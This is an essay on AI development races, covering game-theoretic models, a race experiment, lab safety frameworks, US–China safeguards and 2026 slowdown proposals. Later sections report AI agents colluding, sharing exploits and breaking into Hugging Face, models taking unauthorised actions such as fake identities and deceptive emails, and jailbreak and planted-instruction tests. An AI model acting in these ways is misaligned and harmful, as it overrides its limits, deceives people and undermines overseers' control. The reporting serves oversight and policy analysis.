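The best reason to take the threat to deterrence seriously is that the failures might not be independent. An attack on the command system could stop every launch at once. The cryptography findings make this somewhat easier to imagine, because AI discovered weaknesses that experts had missed for years. The fact that nobody knows how to carry out such an attack is therefore less reassuring than it was. But one mistaken assumption about the enemy's backup system could leave its whole force able to launch. An attacker can't rehearse the complete attack, and a president would have to risk American cities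 on it working the first time.

An AI can test an idea about a cipher on a computer in minutes, but searching an ocean for submarines requires building and deploying sensors. Manufacturing enough interceptors to stop most of a large missile attack would take many years. A rival whose AI was eight months behind would see much of this happening. It could build decoys and extra launchers, put more missiles at sea, or arrange for local commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. Several of these countermeasures are much cheaper than the systems they defeat, which is a large part of why Fearon expects countermeasures to work.

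This objection is weaker if superintelligence arrives suddenly and can direct robots to build things far faster than people do. People who predict a very fast takeoff expect this, and nobody can rule it out. For them to be right, the leader would also have to turn a large research lead into sensors, interceptors and reliable cyberattacks before the rival notices and reacts. The history of science and energy technology suggests that the physical steps are usually the slow ones.

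AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a successful first strike possible. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND study by Geist and Lohn (2018), points out that a government that feared losing its weapons to a first strike might prepare to launch on the first warning, leaving only minutes to discover that the warning was false. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement would not help much if the humans had five minutes to decide and believed that they would lose their only means of striking back if they waited.

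## What formal models say about racing and safety investment

Game theorists have asked whether fear of losing an AI race would make developers cut back on safety, just as fear of a first strike can make a government take risks with its nuclear weapons. Their models can't predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do, but they make every assumption explicit. Seeing those assumptions helps explain why some people expect competition to ruin safety while others expect developers to slow down in time.

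Most of the models solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Every player may still dislike the result, as in an arms race that both sides regret.

### Cutting corners to finish first

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because safety work slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety matters, since nobody else finishes an AI.

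A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Giving up all safety adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is high, capability matters much more than skimping on safety.

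Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But with n equal teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. The formulas for the other cases are longer, but with µ at 2 they give these probabilities of disaster:

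| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams can reduce the risk only if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. This exception has little practical importance, because with enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ, the importance of skill, is above about 3.8, and by then the risk is already down to about 5 percent.

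The surprising result is that ignorance is safest. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI would then work with only that probability. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). These are equal when

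s = Δ / e

so the leader can't be any more careful than this without tempting its rival to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is even slightly ahead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where the players are states developing a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. This makes sense, because states have less reason to cut corners on safety when luck may decide the outcome.

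When states learn about each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a preliminary draft, gives an example in which open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a parameter for decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead equal to a tenth of the full range of safety gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

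How decisive the AI race is depends on what a lead is worth, which is disputed. If rivals copy each advance within months, coming second does little harm, and the pressure to neglect safety should be weak. If a small lead in automated research grows into an overwhelming one, the race is close to winner-takes-all, and knowing that the United States and China are only months apart is itself dangerous.

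### Two firms and a safety threshold

In both models, each player chooses its safety level once, before seeing what the others do. Real developers can watch one another and respond. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where two firms can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which can be thought of as the most capable AI that researchers know how to make safe, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a constant risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

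A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers its profit at the smaller rate β. When they advance side by side, profits therefore grow at α − β per unit of progress. Two firms level at the threshold can pace, which means advancing at speed g and staying safe, or race at speed 1. Racing raises the growth of their profits by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to the hazard. Pacing together is at least as good for both of them if

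effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The actual risk may grow as the firms get further above the threshold, so the effective hazard is the constant risk that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the effective hazard has to be at least 0.05, or roughly 5 percent a year if time is in years.

Slowing down alone is a worse bargain. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gives up its own growth, (1 − g)α, and gets nothing back from the rival. It gains from slowing down only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, that is 15 percent a year:

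| Effective hazard | In this example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | under 5% a year | The firms race. They cannot sustain permanent pacing. |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 15% a year | Racing and pacing are both equilibria. |
| Above (1 − g)α | over 15% a year | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the rival is not. |

The middle range is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe, since each firm will pace only if it expects the other to. Executives describe their situation in much this way. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Amodei agreed but said a deal to pause would be very hard to enforce.

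The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the harm from a rival's progress. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two evenly matched firms would each be 16 percent better off pacing together than racing. But a firm with a small lead would be about 1.5 percent worse off if it slowed down until its rival caught up and the rival kept racing. The loss from going first is small compared with the gain from cooperation, which suggests that modest assurances might be enough to get firms to cooperate.

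In this model, safety research reduces the danger at any given level of capability and, by raising g, also reduces the loss from pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example above, pacing together becomes worthwhile at a hazard of 2 percent a year instead of 5 percent.

The model also gives a reason to start pacing early. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued risk, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Two companies that would have paced each other from the start may therefore be unable to stop racing later, even though the danger has increased.

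*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Each player bears the same expected loss whether it or a rival moves first, so the loss cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a greater hazard favours pacing, because firms that slow down reduce the hazard. The disagreement is therefore about whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. Restraint hardly helps if a rival would build the same dangerous system a month later.

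### Secret models and the delay before anyone notices

Pacing works in the middle range because each firm knows that if it speeds up, its rival will respond by racing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, which delays that response. If the delay is L, a firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival's later response doesn't erase. Pacing therefore stops working if the delay exceeds some limit.

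Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives that limit, the longest delay at which two firms would still pace. The figures below use invented values: a constant hazard, g at 0.5, α − β at 0.1 and a discount rate of 15 percent a year.

| Hazard per year | Mild rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.2) | Fierce rivalry (α = 1.1, β = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months | 1 month |
| 6% | 12 months | 2 months |
| 10% | almost 6 years | 10 months |

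Anthropic's staff had a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public did. Under fierce rivalry, a delay of that length would prevent pacing at a hazard of 6 percent but not at 10 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms see only a small advantage in pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the delay. They would need to be able to tell competitors how capable the newest internal model is, but not how the company built it.

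Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result, that ignorance is safest, because the teams in their model choose only once and can use information about a rival only to decide how hard to compete. When players can respond to each other, they can also use information to punish a rival that breaks a truce. Publishing how close the race is could therefore be harmful unless somebody is trying to slow down, in which case it could be essential.

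A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), adds the problem of trust. In its model, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger comes only from developing more powerful AI, not from having it. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop at a definite point. If each finds out too late, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would lose too much before its rival found out and stopped too.

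Even if a firm quickly learns what its rival is doing, it may worry that the rival is a fanatic who will never stop. It races if it thinks this very likely, but if it is fairly confident that the rival is rational, both will very probably stop. When its confidence is between these levels, better monitoring can at first make matters worse. Two firms may have been willing to stop on an agreed date, but if each can quickly see what the other does, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Monitoring has to be faster still before a firm is willing to stop first and rely on its rival to follow. An agreement would therefore benefit from a rule about who moves first, or from having both sides slow down in small steps.

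### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

None of these models estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies this effect for three laboratories racing through the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. Computing power doubles every six months, and knowledge about safety accumulates with time, so a slower takeoff is usually safer.

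Each of the three laboratories has two selfish reasons to hurry. The first is a commercial prize. A laboratory that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it. The second is that a catastrophe would destroy all three laboratories, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. A common rule that sets a single research share for all three to maximize their joint value would remove both reasons.

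| | Share of compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The prize remains, but each laboratory counts all the risk from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

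The laboratories would still finish with a share of 0.06 percent, because computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. The last row is probably more relevant to policy, since a government is more likely to accept a delay of one year than of four. A one-year delay would still prevent more than a third of the catastrophes.

The gap in risk between racing and the common rule has two causes, the contest itself and the laboratories' failure to count all the risk from their own research. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after the laboratories already count all the risk closes only another 39 percent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the damage will do three times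 as much to win the same prize.

These figures describe a scenario and are not real-world estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows what laboratories' incentives would have to be for them to race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they do.

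The split between the causes also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, laboratories would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize, because they are impatient and bear only part of the risk. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10 percent, though these are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

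### What one laboratory can do

One laboratory that cuts its research alone reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to every laboratory. In Gan's model of three laboratories, if one cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than hoped. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the danger at any given speed would fall, so each would race harder. Research would rise from 50 to 75 percent of compute, the most the requirement would allow, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no speed limit, to have little effect on speed.

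Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about individual restraint. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. According to a university summary (UChicago Harris, 2026), they find that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and if the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. A company that slows down to set an example therefore cannot be sure that its rivals will follow.

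The models agree more about the effect of the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer from any catastrophe.

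Limiting computing power can make AGI less safe when few firms are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but with few enough firms it also makes AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. This suggests that a Chinese laboratory short of chips because of export controls might cut its safety work first. The model doesn't include a rich leader and a poor follower, though, so this is only a possibility to investigate.

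Gan's most unexpected result is that open source would slow laboratories to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory would also have to consider the whole risk, because its research would move all the others forward.

This is a weak argument for today's open-weight models, because their developers publish the finished weights but keep much of the research private. A laboratory that publishes after a delay still gets a head start. Gan's analysis also leaves out foreign rivals. It treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it doesn't count the harm criminals could do with a published model that is good at hacking.

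### From companies to countries

Emery-Xu and colleagues model states, as does Root (2026) in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper on the United States and China. Gan, Fudenberg and Koh, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the two countries.

The players' goals would change the most. Two companies can both get richer as AI improves, but military power is relative. In the extreme case, a rival's progress hurts a state exactly as much as its own progress helps, so α equals β. Fudenberg and Koh exclude this case, but their comparison of racing and pacing still works. The lower limit, (1 − g)(α − β), falls to zero, so pacing together is better than racing at any level of risk. The upper limit, (1 − g)α, doesn't change. Two states that care only about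 relative power would always gain from an agreement, but neither would slow down first unless the risk was very high.

Real governments also want economic growth and medicine, so they are somewhere between this case and the companies' case. They should also care more than a company does about a catastrophe that kills their citizens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a catastrophe costs firms only their profits, and counting losses to the rest of society makes pacing easier to sustain.

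Advocates of racing often assume that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the advocates believe that the hazard is below the lower limit. Two people could accept the same model and still recommend opposite policies if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and the other puts it at 10 percent.

Congress could impose a common rule on American laboratories, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China. An American law would therefore resemble restraint by a single laboratory in Gan's model, though it would cover most of the world's AI compute. It might also slow China more than the model implies, because the laboratories in Gan's model don't copy one another, whereas Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

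States can also use sabotage, war and espionage, which these models of firms leave out. Espionage would let a rival notice a secret project sooner. The general findings, that restraint needs fast detection and is hard to begin alone, probably carry over to states, but the specific numbers of months and percentages do not.

### Whether a longer lead makes the leader safer

The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to Aschenbrenner's safety argument for a long American lead. When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its capability lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/e), so doubling the lead doubles safety until safety reaches its maximum. The leader uses its whole advantage for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin.

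In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's profit rises with its distance from the rival. With β at 1, a leader half a year ahead earns 65 percent more than it would if its rival were level. If it pauses for safety, it lets the rival catch up and loses that extra profit. A larger lead therefore makes the leader less willing to pause immediately, even though it has more time to do so. This supports Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that Washington would use a lead to improve safety.

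The follower may also become more dangerous as it falls behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, uses a risky technology only if it catches up, but a capable and very hostile follower may use it while still behind. Emery and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of this work, report that a larger gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

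How much this matters depends on whether only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. Emery and colleagues also consider the case in which the loser's AI can cause one. The overall risk is then higher, partly because a weak follower skimps more on safety and partly because each side relies on the other's safety work and does less of its own. This assumption seems more realistic, since American and Chinese models are only months apart. In that case, export controls that lengthened the American lead could give American laboratories more time for safety work but still increase the total risk if they made Beijing more hostile and more willing to deploy AI it did not trust.

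## How competition has affected safety in practice

Formal models cannot settle whether rivalry makes developers less careful, because that is a question about behaviour. The available evidence is one laboratory experiment and the record of AI companies' promises, and how and why they later changed them.

### A race game with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and earned more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if tied.

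A winner could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

If both players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round game, each gets 59 points. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win outright. Even at the 90 percent setting, its chance of losing everything would be only 10 percent, and its expected payoff would rise to about 99 points. But if both chose Unsafe in every round, they would tie again, and each could expect only about 7 points.

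Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk would help predict its choices. The data supported neither prediction. The two researchers later added the 10 percent setting, where players chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

Their main findings come from exploratory analysis, meaning that they looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the regressions, a coefficient β multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by e^β:

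| What changed | Model | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | Simple | 0.863 | 2.4 | under 0.001 |
| Same, for a player who had chosen Safe | With interactions | 0.607 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Same, for a player who had chosen Safe | Preregistered | 0.282 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| Player was one step further ahead, after both chose Safe | With interactions | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
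| Same | Preregistered | −0.286 | 0.75 | 0.064 |

In the simple model, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 70 percent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move, compared with 57 percent in the preregistered model. One likely reason for the lower figure is that only the preregistered model allows for differences between pairs. Some pairs play Unsafe throughout, so each player's Unsafe moves follow the other's even if neither is reacting. In the preregistered model, both effects narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

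The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. The coefficients imply that after both had chosen Unsafe, a player one step further ahead had about 23 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe again.

The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people careless, because every player had a rival. The players could not talk or make agreements, and their accidents harmed nobody else. An AI company has lawyers, regulators, employees who may resign and a reputation to protect, so we can learn little about OpenAI or DeepSeek from the size of these effects.

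### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they intend to have in place before training or releasing a model with dangerous abilities. In several of these frameworks, the safeguards depend partly on what competitors do.

Anthropic said in its October 2024 framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk,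 and remain more protective than the rival.

Each clause makes sense for a single company. But if every leading developer reasons the same way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits this but doesn't prevent it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's commitment to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to TIME, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were pushing ahead. This is direct evidence of competitive pressure, since the company itself gave competition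 as a reason for weakening a promise.

Other changes strengthened safeguards. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added protections to new models to keep them from helping with biological weapons, because neither company could rule out that its models would be dangerous otherwise. The companies were competing fiercely at the time, so competition doesn't always prevent costly precautions.

### Testing time, staff and compute

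In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation plausibly does save time, because a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but it can't replace a tester who needs weeks to find dangers those questions don't cover.

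A government review may now lengthen testing. Since August 2026, developers have been able to give US officials a model for up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary framework that the White House has not published. According to sources cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, followers could face fewer hurdles, and the Chinese models that worry Washington most would be exempt.

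There is even less data on safety spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever and now works at Anthropic, wrote when he left OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

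No leading developer regularly publishes what share of its staff, money or compute goes to safety. Published shares would still be hard to interpret. If a company's budget quadrupled while safety's share fell from 10 to 5 percent, its safety spending would double, though the amount of safety work needed might have grown even faster. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety, since filtering a chatbot's output to protect the company's reputation is different from researching whether a model is deceiving its developers.

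### American and Chinese safeguards

The clearest comparison between the United States and China is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 evaluation from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

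CAISI also tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to do so as those built on the American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates", so the department was hardly neutral. Still, the gap seems too large for bias to explain. The models are now old, but the weakness may persist, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks in 2026.

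Chinese developers do work on making their chatbots refuse some requests. China requires public chatbots to register with the authorities, and under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test them on at least 500 questions they should not answer and the chatbots should refuse at least 95 percent. Much of this testing concerns politically forbidden content. Chinese companies have therefore put effort into preventing the failures their government punishes, which suggests that regulation shapes safeguards at least as much as competition does.

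Safety practice also varies a good deal within the United States. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety. It put xAI and Meta in the D range, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The companies with low grades were all followers at the time, which fits the theory that followers take more risks. But they may also have had less money for safety or leaders who cared less about it.

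American models are better at refusing bad requests, but that doesn't prove their developers can control them. Nolan reports that two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations when AISI tested their hacking skills in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users were not facing the same danger.

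### From a petition to a call to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. On 28 July, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

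According to the petition, competition keeps both companies and countries from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These people know the pressure first-hand, but they also have an interest in describing their choices as forced. Their testimony is therefore good evidence that they feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that they could not resist it.

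In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its new model, Astra, because of concerns about hacking. That month, its researchers described how agents testing an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned tasks, started leaving notes for one another and eventually shared partial exploits. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

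A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

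He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His point about research is reasonable, but it also means that the best time to slow down is when the leader has the most to lose by stopping.

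Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chair, soon agreed that AI development should slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

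### China as a reason not to slow down

Critics of Anthropic's plan for an AI slowdown soon brought up China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had insisted in a series of posts that winning was important. Trump also said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers.

Amodei argues against stopping altogether because he does not want authoritarian states such as China to build powerful AI first. His September essay called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry rejected the essay two days later, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). To Beijing, a proposal to slow American companies while holding China back further looked much like a plan to keep the United States ahead.

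None of this shows that China would have used an American slowdown to take the lead, since its progress depends partly on copying American models. The argument that it would was still politically persuasive, because nobody could promise Trump that China would slow down too. But in September the two governments took the small step of moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### The White House Accord

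On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
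- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside who also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the people doing all of this

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, though Trump called it "morally binding". It says laws may eventually make sense, and Amodei described it as only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

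The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. The accord's last two layers, an outside auditor and a board committee, could help with this problem because executives would find them harder to ignore than their own staff. But the accord would help less if the main problem is speed rather than carelessness, since a company can pass the checks in all four layers and still develop AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

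By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies were moving too fast. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

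### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Six days after that report, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and announced a less strict limit for Anthropic. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His proposed law would require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

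These delays can be compared with two leads. Mythos Preview was ahead of OpenAI's best public model in hacking for about three weeks, and Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and 2025:

| Delay | As a share of a three-week lead over OpenAI | As a share of a seven-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 67% | 7% |
| Six weeks | 200% | 20% |
| 60 to 90 days | about 290% to 430% | about 28% to 42% |

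The waiting periods would use up less of the lead than it appears from the table, because the previous model can keep helping with research. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set research back by only about seven days of progress at the new speed.

By this measure, American competitors limit Anthropic much more than China does. A company that waited 90 days on its own could easily fall behind OpenAI, but a law requiring every American developer to wait that long would use less than half of the country's usual lead over China. This is a good argument for a common American rule, and it makes competition with China a weaker excuse for not having one.

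The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself in earnest. The six waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei called the wait a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow over time.

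Leading AI companies sometimes use their lead for safety. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale while other organisations fixed software flaws, and OpenAI slowed Astra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Mythos decision supports his claim.

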